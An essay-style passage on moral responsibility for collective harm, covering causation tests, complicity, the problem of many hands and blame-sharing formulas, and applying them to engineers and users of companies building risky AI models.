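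Any three of the five people are enough to move the car. A's push is a cause because in a set of three that includes A, such as ABC, the other two could not have moved the car without A. The same is true of the other four people's pushes. A bystander's cheering is not a cause, because any set that includes it and is enough to move the car would still be enough without it.

Katz imagines 10,000 strangers who each throw a rock at a man called Chen. All the rocks hit him at once, and any ten would have killed him. No thrower made the difference between life and death, but it would be absurd to say that none of them helped to kill him. Kutz's principle doesn't apply to these strangers, because they have no joint project. The NESS test does apply, since each rock belongs to many sets of ten that would have been just enough to kill him.

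Suppose a person is a cause of an outcome if they belong to some group just large enough to produce it. The difficulty is that this test counts so many people as causes. If an AI company needs 10 million subscribers to pay for its next model and has 15 million, every subscriber belongs to some group of exactly 10 million, so all 15 million are causes of the model. Katz accepts this kind of result for customers of a large shop that sells dresses made by slaves, but admits that each customer's contribution is very small. Katz therefore thinks we may need other moral reasons to explain what is wrong with contributing, and doubts that complicity makes such purchases wrong in most cases, all things considered. *Valuing Unnecessary Causal Contributions* raised a similar doubt about votes that a winning candidate didn't need.

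Torpman thinks that the test can still give people a reason to act, but he considers a case that makes this hard to believe. A builder is about to fall from a wobbly scaffold, and saving him would take five bystanders holding it together. You are one of the five, and you know that the other four won't help. Since one missing person is enough to make the builder fall, you count as a cause of the fall if you stay away, and Torpman accepts that you have some reason to step in. He replies that the danger to you and the time it would take outweigh that reason. But if stepping in were safe and took no time, he would have to say that you should do it, even though it would achieve nothing.

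### Whose waste drowned Robinson?

Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland, in *Responding to Global Poverty*, look for the people who actually caused the harm. *Individual contributions to collective harm* (2019) describes and criticises their account. In their example, Robinson lives on a small island in a lake. Tom and 50 other people shovel garden waste into the lake until the water rises and drowns Robinson, though 40 loads would have been enough.

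If the 51 people shovel their waste into the lake one after another, the first 40 drown Robinson and the last 11 do not contribute to his death. If they all shovel at the same moment, each load helps raise the water, so each person probably contributes. Barry and Øverland argue that Tom has a reason to keep his waste out of the lake because he *might* be one of the people who drown Robinson. If he doesn't know his place in line, the probability that he is one of them is 40/51, or about 78%. His reason is stronger when the probability is higher or the harm is worse.

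This covers some cases in which expected marginal harm is zero, such as when Kagan's customer knows that exactly 66 other people will buy a chicken. On Barry and Øverland's account, a customer who doesn't know their place in line still has a 50/67 chance (about 75%) of making one of the 50 purchases that led the butcher to order two more crates.

The account also distinguishes between engineers whose methods a company uses in a model and those whose methods it abandons. If the model causes a catastrophe, an engineer whose method was used belongs to the set of people who caused it, but a colleague who spent the year on a method that failed probably doesn't. Neither could have been sure beforehand whether they would belong to that set, so both had a reason to worry.

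*Individual contributions to collective harm* objects that someone who knows they are too late to be in the set has no reason of this kind to stop. If Tom arrives 41st and has counted the loads, he can add his own. Yet many people think there is always something wrong with certain acts, such as voting for an evil politician, even when the voter knows the vote can't contribute to the harm.

A more basic objection is that Barry and Øverland don't explain what is wrong with belonging to the set if Robinson would have drowned anyway. They could answer that each person affects exactly how and when he drowns. Losing even a few minutes of life matters, but one joyride may only make a drought imperceptibly worse for a great many people. Timing matters much more for the example engineer, whose year of work brings dangerous AI 21 minutes closer if nobody takes their place. If AI then kills all 8 billion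 people, dying 21 minutes sooner means they lose about 320,000 years of life in total. However, this answer relies on the engineer having made a difference after all, so it doesn't apply to one whose replacement would have worked just as fast.

### Helping and taking part

On Nefsky's account of voting, an act can help without making a difference if the outcome might fail for lack of such acts. The account also applies to other collective harms and benefits. Asker (2023), in *The problem of collective impact*, points out a second condition that Nefsky leaves implicit. It must be possible that the outcome will occur at least partly because enough people act in that way. In the case of the thirsty men in the desert, adding a pint of water to the cart can help as long as nobody knows whether the cart will get enough.

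These conditions exclude some causes that pass the NESS test. Asker imagines passengers bailing out a ship that is taking on water. They don't know that it has infallible pumps, which would start just in time if the passengers failed. If the passengers bail fast enough, they are part of what keeps the ship afloat, but their work is superfluous because the ship was never going to sink. Nefsky (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, draws the same distinction between causal contributions that make progress and those that don't.

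An engineer can therefore have a reason to stop working even if no single departure would change the outcome, provided that whether a catastrophe happens is still open and depends partly on how many people stop. Asker doubts that this reason is always strong. If government regulation will probably matter far more than engineers' choices, one engineer has only a small chance of making a small contribution to preventing it. Anyone who thinks a tiny chance of making a difference is too weak a reason should think the same of a tiny chance of helping.

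Wieland and van Oeveren (2020), in *Participation and Superfluity*, try to do without either kind of influence. They hold that people participate in a group's harm if they add to whatever causes it, such as the amount of greenhouse gas in the air, and enough others do the same. Participants don't need any particular intention, so drivers count as well as airmen. Wieland and van Oeveren think such participation is by itself a reason not to add anything.

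Nefsky (2023), in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, replies with a vending machine. Three walkers meet two starving hikers near a machine that sells granola bars for $4 each and gives no change. One walker has $5, another has $10 and the third has only a quarter. The notes buy three bars. The quarter brings the total to $15.25, which still buys three. It adds to the money in the machine, so on Wieland and van Oeveren's account the third walker has a moral reason to put it in. Nefsky finds this implausible, because the quarter does nothing for the hikers. (It fails the NESS test too, since no combination of the walkers' money buys an extra bar because of it.)

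In another of her cases, two villains are flooding a canal to drown a man who can't swim. You get in to rescue him, and your body raises the water level by an amount that can't possibly affect him. It would be ridiculous to say you had joined the villains, even in a small way.

Nefsky also points out that people can add something without doing nearly enough. If any addition makes someone a participant, a person with a pint of water could participate by pouring a single drop into the cart and keeping the rest. But if everybody did that, the men in the desert would stay thirsty. She raises a similar problem for Kutz. Someone who thinks their pint is useless won't see pouring it in as doing their part. If showing solidarity were enough, they could hold up a banner and keep the water.

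Nefsky concludes that people have a reason to join in only if doing so can help to bring about the outcome. Complicity, fairness and other considerations can then strengthen that reason. This seems right about what people should do to prevent a harm. But Nefsky sets aside cases like that of George, the chemist who considers a job in a weapons laboratory. If the harm is inevitable, nobody can help to prevent it, so any reason for George to refuse must have a different source. The same is true of an engineer whose departure would change nothing.

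Wieland (2021), in *Participation and Degrees*, suggests a reason not to join in a harm that will happen anyway. In the paper's example, thousands of people stand beside a boulder at the top of a cliff. The boulder blocks a man's sunlight, and he will pay them to help push it over, although it will kill a crowd below. Enough people are already pushing to send it over the edge. Wieland argues that by joining them you would show that you were "willing to be a person who together with others kills the crowd". That displays indifference to the victims. The more likely the group is to do harm, the stronger the reason not to join.

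Nefsky objects that this reason is strongest when the harm is certain and nobody can prevent it. That would be strange in a theory of how to prevent harm, but much less so in a theory of blame. Most people would think badly of someone who saw that the crowd was doomed and decided to earn money from it.

### The engineer, the cleaner and the paying user

To compare these accounts, suppose that a company's model causes a catastrophe. Three people were involved with the company: an engineer who improved the model's pretraining, a cleaner who worked in the company's offices at night, and a user who paid for a monthly subscription, mostly to get help with spreadsheets. All three knew of the danger, but the catastrophe would still have happened if any one of them had stayed away.

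Kutz's account clearly covers the engineer, who shared the goal of building powerful models and worked towards it. It is less clear whether it covers the cleaner. Katz thinks that, on Kutz's account, all of a company's employees share its overall goal and bear some responsibility for what it does, though some may bear more than others. But Kutz's reply to Miriam doesn't work against the cleaner. Emptying bins makes just as much sense in an insurance office, so we can fully explain the cleaner's work without mentioning AI.

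The account doesn't cover the user. Katz considers the suggestion that customers join a company's project because it can't succeed without them, but replies that someone who buys a dress only wants the dress. Similarly, the user wanted a finished spreadsheet and wasn't trying to help the company build anything.

By the NESS test, the engineer and the user are both causes if the company could have managed with slightly less research and slightly less money, but could not have managed without either. The cleaner is also a cause if nobody could have worked in the building without any cleaning. Barry and Øverland would ask when the user started paying, because a subscription could have helped pay for training the model only if it began before the training was done.

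| What matters | Engineer | Cleaner | Paying user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intention to take part in a joint project | Clearly present | Doubtful | Absent |
| Necessary element of a sufficient set | Yes | Yes, if the work required some cleaning | Yes |
| Chance of belonging to the set that caused the harm | High if the company was likely to use the engineer's methods | Unclear | Depends on when the user paid |
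| Helping to prevent the harm by stopping | Possible while the outcome is open | Barely possible | Possible, but the contribution is small |
| Knowingly joining a group that may do harm | Yes | Arguably | Arguably |

Only the first row separates the engineer sharply from the user, and it matches what most people would probably say. It also shows why an employee fits Kutz's model better than a driver does. A Sunday drive would be just as enjoyable if nobody else owned a car, but making pretraining 1% cheaper would be pointless if nobody else collected the data, ran the chips and trained the model. The engineer's work depends on a shared plan, and the company pays the engineer to carry out part of it.

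Kutz has a looser principle for people without a shared plan. As Wieland explains, it applies to anyone who takes part in a "way of life" that causes harm. This covers the driver, but also almost everybody in a rich country, so we learn little about any one of them by applying it. An engineer can at least leave the group by resigning.

Kutz's account also applies to some people who are trying to reduce the danger. A safety researcher who helps prepare a model for release shares the goal of building and selling it. Wieland discusses a similar case, in which someone pushes the boulder because they need the money to save ten other lives. This person still belongs to the group that kills the crowd, but has a good enough reason to join and may not be indifferent to the victims. A safety researcher can offer a similar defense if their work makes a catastrophe less likely. None of these accounts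 gives anyone a numerical share of the blame.

### What if the catastrophe never happens?

The example engineer's project has a 10% chance of killing everybody, so it will most likely kill nobody. In that case, the NESS test can't identify causes of the catastrophe, because no catastrophe happened. Kutz's principle applies to wrongs as well as harms, so whether the engineer is to blame under it depends largely on whether creating such a risk is wrong even if no harm results.

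Wieland's main examples are parties during the COVID-19 pandemic. One has so many guests that the virus will certainly spread and overwhelm the hospitals, and another has so few that this can't happen. A third will have many guests, but nobody can tell whether there will be too many. Wieland thinks you have a strong reason to avoid the first party, none to avoid the second and a moderate one to avoid the third. By going to the third, you become one of the people who risked other people's lives, even if everyone stays healthy. Wieland judges you by what you could have known when you decided to go, and compares this to the legal distinction between knowingly causing harm and being reckless.

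People judge more ordinary risks in the same way. Suppose five friends drop bricks from a bridge onto a motorway at night and miss every car. They could hardly claim that none of them had taken part in a wrong. If a brick had killed a driver, they would also have had to answer for a death, even though their knowledge and intentions would have been the same. Philosophers call this moral luck, and they disagree about whether it should affect how much we blame people.

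But creating a risk isn't always wrong. Surgeons and airline pilots put people in danger, usually with their consent and for their benefit. Most of the people whom advanced AI might kill have not agreed to the risk, which makes it harder to justify. The companies' defenders can answer that AI will benefit those people too, or that a less careful rival would put them in greater danger. If one of these answers is good enough, the company does no wrong by taking the risk, so the engineer isn't complicit in a wrong. Engineers who agree with Coxon that their company is acting irresponsibly can't defend themselves this way.

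## Why is it hard to find anyone responsible in a large organisation?

An engineer can admit that their company did wrong and still say that someone else was responsible. Managers chose the release date, another team ran the safety tests, and the board approved the budget. Each of them can say the same. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). He was writing about governments, where so many officials contribute to a policy in so many ways that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible for it.

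Finding someone responsible can be hard for two reasons. Investigators may be unable to find out who did what, even though somebody acted badly. Or they may learn what everyone did and find that nobody did enough wrong to deserve blame for the result. Better records would help only with the first problem.

### From governments to software

In 1996, Helen Nissenbaum warned that computers would make it even harder to hold people to account. She described four barriers, and returned to them with three colleagues in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022):

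- Many hands: different groups write different parts of a program, borrow other parts from outside and run it all on hardware that someone else made. A fault can lie in any part or in how the parts fit together.
- Bugs: developers treat errors as a natural hazard of programming, for which nobody is to blame.
- The computer as scapegoat: people blame the machine and stop looking for a person. Nissenbaum compared this to blaming the bullet for a shooting.
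- Ownership without liability: companies own and sell software but deny responsibility for what it does, often in terms of service that users accept with a click.

Machine learning has made bugs a better excuse. If a payroll program underpays someone, a programmer can usually find the faulty line of code. But a system that learns from data will make some mistakes even if everybody did their job well. Cooper and colleagues imagine a system that detects skin cancer and is right 94% of the time in tests. Its developers can say they expected the errors if it does equally well in use, and can blame a bug if it does much worse.

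Machine learning also increases the number of people involved. Developers often start from a model that another company has trained, which is the work of many people. Its makers designed it for general use and may know nothing about the particular use that harms someone.

### Who knows what in a training pipeline?

Cooper and colleagues describe the usual steps in building a machine-learning system. People define a task and collect data, choose a type of model, train many versions, keep the one that scores best and monitor it in use. Different people may do each step.

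To see how knowledge can get lost between them, suppose that the developers test the skin cancer system on 9,600 photographs of light skin and 400 of dark skin. It is right about 95% of the light-skin photographs and 70% of the dark-skin ones, so its overall accuracy is

(9,600 × 0.95 + 400 × 0.70) / 10,000 = 94%.

A hospital then buys the system. Half of its patients have dark skin, so the accuracy there is only 82.5%, and doctors who rely on it miss cancers.

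| Group | What it decides | What it knows | What it doesn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data team | Which photographs to collect | 96% of them show light skin | Who will buy the system |
| Modelling team | Which existing model to adapt | How well it learns from the photographs | What data its original makers used |
| Evaluation team | How to measure accuracy | Overall accuracy is 94% | Accuracy on dark skin is 70% |
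| Product manager | Whether to sell the system | It passed the test | What the test left out |
| Hospital | Whether to use it | Half its patients have dark skin | Which photographs the developers used |

Nobody knew both what the data team knew and what the hospital knew, though anyone who did would have seen the danger. The evaluation team could have found the problem by calculating the accuracy for each skin colour separately, so its ignorance is a poor excuse. Cooper and colleagues regard tracing harms through a pipeline as a technical challenge that people can overcome. They seem right in this example, because someone was responsible even though the number of people involved made it hard to see who.

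Companies that train large language models can divide knowledge in the same way. A pretraining engineer may know how much computation a new method saves but not the results of the latest tests for dangerous capabilities. The people who run those tests may not know how much more capable the next model will be.

### How can everyone escape blame?

A person normally deserves blame for a harm only if they caused it, knew or could have known that it might happen, could have acted differently, and did something wrong. All four conditions can fail for every member of a group that does harm.

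- Causation: five directors vote unanimously to release a dangerous model, although three votes would have been enough. The company would have released it without any one of them.
- Knowledge: as with the skin cancer system, each person knows only one of the facts that together reveal the danger.
- Control: an engineer who sees the danger has no power to stop the release, and the director who could stop it never hears of the danger.
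- Wrongdoing: fifty teams each accept a 1% chance that their part has a serious flaw, which might be a reasonable standard for one part. If the flaws are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 40%, but nobody ever decided that 40% was acceptable.

The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a group can be responsible for an outcome even when none of its members is, which Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, discuss as the "problem of no hands". Voting procedures can produce cases that look like this. Suppose three managers agree to release a model if a majority of them accepts each of three claims:

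| | The tests are reliable | The safeguards work | The company could withdraw the model | So release it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager A | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Manager B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Manager C | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | |

All three managers think the company should withhold the model, but their procedure requires them to release it. Braham and van Hees reply that it is too quick to conclude from joint action that individuals are not responsible. These managers can see what their procedure will lead to before the model is released. If none of them speaks up, we can blame each of them for staying silent.

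Thompson also thinks that individuals escape responsibility too easily. In *Designing Responsibility* (2017), he discusses the excuse "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have", which is more often true in organisations because their members are easier to replace. If we accept it from one person, we have to accept it from every possible replacement, and then nobody is responsible. He therefore uses a test of causation much like the NESS test, under which all five directors helped to cause the release.

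Thompson's argument will not persuade someone willing to accept that nobody was responsible. But even people who have used the excuse may not believe it. Andrew Fastow, the finance chief who hid the energy company Enron's losses, said that if he had refused, "they would have just found another CFO". He added that this didn't excuse him, any more than it would excuse a murderer.

Thompson also advises describing outcomes more precisely. After an oil spill, it may be impossible to name one person who caused all the damage, but much easier to find out who skipped a safety check on the well. Similarly, we can ask who decided to measure only overall accuracy, even if we may not be able to say who caused the missed cancers.

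He is also strict about ignorance as an excuse. An executive is at fault for an employee's mistake if mistakes of that kind were likely, even if the executive didn't foresee who would make it or how. Such mistakes are likely when a company strongly rewards its staff for finishing quickly, so an AI executive who sets a tight release date should expect someone to cut a test short.

Officials who deny they had control by saying "I had no choice" usually mean that they disliked all their choices. Thompson compares them to Aristotle's sea captain, who must throw his cargo overboard in a storm or lose the ship. The captain still chooses which to do. Government regulators may have had to allow risky drilling in deep water, but they could still have made the oil companies spend more on safety.

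Thompson concedes that everybody's faults, added together, can still seem far too small for the disaster. This can happen with the fifty teams, because their minor risks can add up to a large one without anyone having taken a large risk.

### The company, its leaders or everyone?

One response is to hold only the organisation responsible. This avoids making scapegoats of junior staff, and the organisation is best able to compensate victims and change its practices. But this approach treats all members alike, however much each contributed. The burden also still falls on individuals, who suffer the consequences of any penalty and have to carry out any reforms.

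Philosophers have argued about whether an organisation can be a moral agent. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, assume that it can, but only because its members are moral agents. Thompson thinks little depends on the answer, since a court can fine a company either way.

Thompson uses the commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 to show what goes wrong without individual blame. The commission interviewed hundreds of people and deliberately blamed none of the officials who had failed to prevent the attacks. One of its chairs later explained that a list of "bad actors" would have split the commission and destroyed its credibility. Thompson accepts that the chairs' political reasons were understandable, but argues that ignoring individual responsibility made the report a worse guide for later officials.

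Another response is to blame whoever is in charge. Leaders are easy to identify, and they set the deadlines and incentives that make mistakes likely. But some leaders could not have prevented a particular failure, while others say they "take responsibility" and then suffer no consequences. In 1980, Thompson argued that blaming only the top of the hierarchy distorts the idea of responsibility as much as blaming only the group does.

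He objects to holding *only* the organisation responsible, and prefers to look at what each person did, knew and could have done. This is compatible with also fining the company and dismissing its chief executive.

Porter and colleagues separate four meanings of "responsible", which makes these answers easier to combine. A person can be a cause of something, have a duty connected with it, be legally liable for it or be morally responsible for it. A pretraining engineer might be one of the causes of a catastrophe and partly to blame for it without being legally liable. Porter and colleagues also hold that employers shouldn't give people conflicting duties. If a manager gives an engineer a deadline that leaves no time to make a system safe, the manager is partly to blame for an unsafe system.

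Thompson would fill the remaining gap with forward-looking responsibility. He proposes appointing people whose job is to look for dangerous flaws in how an organisation works and get them fixed. If they don't, we will know whom to blame, even if many people contributed to the disaster. He admits the irony of adding more people to solve a problem caused by having many people involved. These overseers need to be independent, but they also need to know the organisation well, and they often get that knowledge through friendships with the staff they oversee.

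Persson and Hedlund (2021) ask in *The future of AI in our hands?* who has a forward-looking responsibility to guide AI in a good direction. They borrow five principles for assigning responsibility from debates about climate change: effectiveness, equality, desert, need and ability. They conclude that ability matters whichever principle we prefer, and that people can't be responsible for something they have no influence over.

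By that standard, AI experts have more responsibility than most people, because they can foresee effects that outsiders would miss. These include the side effects of systems that work as intended. For example, an algorithm that recommends what users already like may also keep them from seeing opposing views. A programmer who writes part of it might not foresee this, but programmers as a profession could if they shared what they know. But relying on experts to steer AI also gives them more power over a technology that affects everyone else.

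### What do developers say about themselves?

Tricia Griffin interviewed more than 40 AI developers for a PhD thesis on their ethics. In Maastricht University's *AI's moral architects*, she says that developers compartmentalise their work but know that they make ethical choices. According to Griffin, building only a small piece of a system gives them "plausible deniability", which makes it easier to go along with a project. She would leave legal responsibility with companies or their chief executives but expect developers to account for their own choices.

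Griffin describes developers who face these choices with little help. One had to balance fairness against safety and aimed for a compromise without understanding what it would involve. Developers who object to a request can resign, pretend it isn't technically possible, or do the job badly on purpose. They can also go public, but that often means giving up their career.

The article *Excuses, excuses* (2025) compares developers' statements in several studies with the excuses that Thompson and Nissenbaum discuss. It concludes that developers see themselves as responsible for more than their job description, but that they lack a community that could examine their choices and often work in places that make it hard to act on their values. It also argues that the industry cannot justify depending on developers while treating them as if they had no moral say.

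Other people can help to hide the role of developers. In January, iHub (2026), a Dutch research centre on digitalisation, announced a talk on how the writers of AI ethics guidelines do this through their choice of language. For instance, the rule "AI systems should be fair" doesn't mention who has to make them fair.

Developers also disagree about what accountability is. *Algorithmic Accountability as a Virtue or a Mechanism?* (2025) reports interviews with 17 developers. Those who judged actions mainly by their consequences typically saw accountability as a form of quality control. A developer with that view might feel they had done their duty once a system passed its tests, even if they doubted that anyone should build it.

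These studies are small, and developers who agree to an interview about ethics may think about it more than their colleagues do. Interviews also can't show whether people act differently when they are one of many contributors.

### Do people act worse when they probably won't matter?

*Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (Falk, Neuber and Szech, 2019) tested this with real mice. The researchers offered 252 people, mostly students, €10 each to agree to have healthy mice gassed. Everyone first saw a video of mice dying this way. Of the 124 people who each decided the fate of one mouse, 46.0% took the money.

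The other 128 decided in groups of eight, and each group had eight mice. Anyone who agreed to the killing got €10, but if even one person agreed, all eight mice died. In this condition, 58.6% took the money, and every mouse in every group died. (The mice were left over from laboratory breeding, and the laboratory would otherwise have killed them all. The participants learned this only afterwards.)

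The rise from 46.0% to 58.6% in the share of people who took the money is better evidence that groups change behaviour than the deaths of all the group mice. Those deaths mostly reflect the rule that a group's mice survived only if all eight members refused the money. If people in groups had behaved as they did alone, the chance of that would have been 0.54^8, or less than 1%.

Participants' beliefs seem to explain much of that rise. Their own refusal could save the mice only if all seven other members also refused the money, so the researchers asked them how likely that was. Those who thought it less likely were much more willing to kill. Most participants still overestimated the chance. With 41.4% of people refusing, it was about 1 in 480, but a quarter of participants put it above 35%.

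People who had taken the money might have exaggerated how selfish the others were to justify themselves. To check for this, the researchers ran a second experiment in which they asked people who weren't taking part to predict the results, and their beliefs were very similar.

The second experiment, reported in an earlier version of the paper (Falk and Szech 2017), replaced the mice with a charity for children with cancer. Each of 481 people could keep €10 or have €15 donated to the charity. For those in groups of eight, the charity got nothing if any member kept the money.

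| | Kept the money |
|---|---|
| Deciding alone | 39.7% |
| In a group, all deciding at once | 58.3% |
| In a group, deciding one after another | 72.1% |

When the participants unexpectedly had to choose again, selfish choices rose by a further 12.5 percentage points in groups that decided at the same time and 14.2 points in groups that took turns. Selfish choices hardly changed among people who decided alone. Group members had learned from the first round that other people were likely to ruin the donation anyway.

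It isn't obvious that all these people acted less morally. In the groups that took turns, almost nobody gave up the money after learning that an earlier member had kept it. By then the donation was lost, so giving up €10 would have helped no one. A consequentialist would say these people were right to keep it. But about 18% of the participants who were certain they couldn't save the mice still refused to be paid for the killing. They seem to have thought that taking part was wrong whatever difference it made, as defenders of complicity-based views do.

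Falk and Szech conclude that an organisation that wants to behave well should make individuals responsible for decisions, rather than let a group do harm whenever its least scrupulous member is willing. An engineer's position most closely resembles the experiment when several people could do the same job and the company needs only one of them to accept. The experiment is less like the work of a whole AI company, where no willing employee could build the model alone.

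### Whom does the public blame?

*Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023) reports three studies, with 1,153 participants in total, of how people divide blame when an AI system causes harm. In one study, 406 Americans read about Taylor, who goes to hospital with symptoms of a heart attack. An AI system decides that her case isn't urgent. Depending on the version of the story, the system gives no reason, or gives as its reason that she has no earlier medical conditions or that she is a woman. After eight hours, she either gets medicine or dies. Participants rated how much blame the AI system, its developer and the hospital each deserved, from 0 to 6.

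People blamed the developer most when the system discriminated against Taylor for being a woman. Her death increased blame on the hospital more than on the developer. Lima and colleagues suggest that people blame each party for what it controls, since developers decide how the system reasons and the hospital decides whether to use it.

How much people blamed the machine depended mainly on whether they thought it made sense to blame a machine at all. Whether the case involved discrimination or death made little difference. People who thought a machine could sensibly be blamed blamed it about as much as they blamed the humans, which is some evidence that Nissenbaum was right to worry about scapegoats.

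But blaming the machine doesn't necessarily reduce the blame people place on humans. In an earlier study about a rejected job application, participants who mentioned the developer or the company when explaining their ratings blamed the AI system less than others did, but blamed the humans no more. In the hospital study, participants who mentioned them did blame the humans slightly more. So people don't seem to treat blame as a fixed amount to be shared out.

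Lima and colleagues asked about "the developer" as a single party, so their participants never had to decide how much to blame the person who collected the data, the person who chose the test or any one of thousands of engineers.

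## Does expected marginal harm measure blame correctly?

Expected marginal harm can be calculated even for one engineer among thousands. The example engineer adds 3,200 expected deaths a year if nobody would take their place, or 160 if other people would do 95% of the work. The driver with worn brakes adds 0.05 expected deaths per trip if the truck would otherwise stay in the yard. If these figures measured blame, we could use them to compare how blameworthy any two people are, whatever they did.

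The best argument for the measure is that it gets choices right when dividing the total among the contributors gets them wrong. The coastguards who crowded into the large rescue boat showed that counting shares can draw people to a rescue that already has enough help. Parfit describes a case in which it draws people away from a rescue that needs them. A hundred people will die unless you and three others, the only available rescuers, all go to save them. You could instead save fifty people somewhere else by yourself. Your share of the joint rescue would be 25 lives, so by that count you should save the fifty, but then the hundred die. If you compare what happens when you join with what happens when you don't, joining is worth a hundred lives.

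The measure also accounts for both probability and stakes, since halving either the probability of a harm or the number of victims halves the result. Nye and colleagues use this kind of reasoning to explain why activists should spend more time organising unions and less time arguing with hostile strangers on social media. They add that people don't have to be consequentialists to accept this reasoning. Someone can weigh harms and benefits by their probability and still think it worse to harm a person than to fail to help one.

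The arguments so far concern what to do. Even if expected marginal harm is a good way to choose between acts, it may be a bad way to judge the person who acted.

### Should the shares add up?

Suppose five people push a stranger's car over a cliff for fun, though three would have been enough. No single push made a difference, so each person's actual marginal harm is zero, and the total is also zero even though the car is destroyed. Now suppose only two people push, and neither could have moved the car alone. Each person's marginal harm is the whole car, so the total is two cars even though only one was destroyed.

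Sempere (2019) argues in *Shapley values* that comparing the world with and without a person fails in cases with several contributors. He prefers the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide the gains from cooperation. If contributors arrive one at a time, a person's Shapley value is the change their arrival makes, averaged over all possible orders. If three of the five are enough, the car goes over when the third person arrives. Each person is third in a fifth of the orders, so each gets 1/5. If there are only two people and both are needed, the car goes over when the second arrives, so each gets 1/2.

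In *Responsibility and Blame* (2004), Chockler and Halpern measure responsibility by how close a person's act came to being decisive. A person's degree of responsibility is 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that person's act. If five people push something that takes three to move, two of the others would have to stop before any one push became decisive, so each person's degree is 1/(2 + 1) = 1/3. If two people push and both are needed, nothing has to change, so each has a degree of 1.

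| | Three of five are enough | Both of two are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Actual marginal harm | 0 each, 0 in total | 1 each, 2 in total |
| Shapley value | 1/5 each, 1 in total | 1/2 each, 1 in total |
| Degree of responsibility | 1/3 each, 5/3 in total | 1 each, 2 in total |

Only the Shapley values add up to one car. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) points out that degrees of responsibility don't behave like probabilities, even though they lie between 0 and 1. Each of the winner's supporters has a degree of responsibility of 1/6 if the vote is 11 to 0, and of 1 if it is 6 to 5. Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, reports that this matches how people allocate responsibility, at least qualitatively.

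The culprits' payments should add up to the price of the car, because the owner lost only one car. But courts sometimes apply joint and several liability, which lets the owner recover the full price from any one culprit, who must then try to get some of it back from the others. Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, think this rule reflects considerations besides how much each person is to blame, such as the possibility that one culprit has no money.

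Blame doesn't have to add up in this way. Suppose the police arrest a gunman for murder, then discover that a second gunman, acting independently, fired at the same moment and that either shot would have killed the victim. Few people would conclude that the first gunman is only half as blameworthy as they had thought. Friedenberg and Halpern also mention the philosopher David Cooper, who compared a group's responsibility to the flavour of a stew, which comes from how the ingredients combine and can't be divided among them.

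The shares' failure to add up is therefore no objection to expected marginal harm. The zeros in the table are more troubling, since nobody thinks the five people are all blameless. But those zeros show each push's marginal harm in hindsight. If each person thought that each of the other four had a 50% chance of joining in, the probability that exactly two would join was 6/16, so the expected marginal harm of a push was more than a third of a car. If the chance was 90% each, the expected harm was about 5% of a car. It falls to zero only when people can be sure that more than enough others will take part.

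When a large group causes harm together, each member's expected marginal harm can easily be close to zero. Friedenberg and Halpern describe 100 fishermen who share a lake in which all the fish will die if ten or more of them overfish. Each expects at least ten others to overfish, so they all do, and their predictions about each other are correct. Yet each one's expected marginal harm is practically zero, because his overfishing makes a difference only if exactly nine others overfish. Even if he thought each of the other 99 was only 50% likely to overfish, the chance of that would be about three in a billion billion.

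Friedenberg and Halpern therefore start with the group. They ask how much less likely the loss of the fish would have been if the fishermen had coordinated, and reduce the result according to how costly coordination was. Fishermen who have no common language are hardly to blame. If they could easily have agreed to fine anyone who overfished, the group may have a degree of blame close to 1, and the Shapley value then gives each of them about 1/100. It is the only way of dividing the blame that meets three conditions:

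- The individual shares add up to the group's blame.
- People's names make no difference to their shares.
- If someone adds at least as much to the blame of every possible group in one situation as in another, their share is at least as large in the first.

Another example is a committee of seven in which five members vote down a bill that everyone wanted to pass. One of the five thought each of the others had a 60% chance of voting yes, and that members could raise this by putting pressure on each other. Given her beliefs, the committee's degree of blame is 0.390 and her own is 0.073. If it had been easier for her to change her vote, her blame would have been 0.120. If she had expected pressure to be less effective, the committee's blame would have fallen to 0.317 but hers would have risen to 0.079, because the group could have done less to change the result while her own vote would have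 mattered more.

If the 10,000 engineers in the example were interchangeable, each would have a Shapley value of 80,000 deaths, the average harm. In a random order, an engineer is equally likely to arrive in any position, so the calculation is the same as for a shopper who thinks every possible number of other buyers is equally likely. The Shapley value may be a fair way to divide the blame for what all the engineers did, but, like the average, it is a poor guide to whether one of them should quit. The coastguards would also be wrong to choose the rescue with the larger Shapley value.

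### Whose estimate of the risk counts?

Ruth and Felix do identical work on the same pretraining team. Ruth thinks the project has a 10% chance of killing everyone, while Felix puts it at 0.1%. Both think a year's delay would cut the risk by a tenth. If nobody would replace them, Ruth adds 3,200 expected deaths a year by her own estimate, and Felix adds 32 by his. As with Coxon's former colleagues at OpenAI and Anthropic, the person who takes the danger more seriously seems more to blame. But if only a person's own beliefs count, Felix can keep his estimate low by never looking into the risk.

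Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, define a person's degree of blameworthiness for a bad outcome, compared with some alternative act, as

(p − p′) × (N − c)/N

where p is the probability of the outcome given what the person did, and p′ is its probability given the alternative. If the alternative would have been no safer, the degree is zero. The letter c stands for how much more the alternative would have cost the person, and N sets how much we let cost excuse them. The larger N is, the less cost matters. To get the overall degree, we use whichever alternative gives the highest result.

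The second factor explains why we hardly blame someone who could have saved a friend only by dying in their place. The sacrifice would have prevented an otherwise certain death, so p − p′ is 1, but its cost is about as high as it could be. For Ruth, p − p′ is 3,200 divided by 8 billion, or 1 in 2.5 million. If the cost to her of quitting is a quarter of N, her degree of blameworthiness for extinction is about 1 in 3.3 million.

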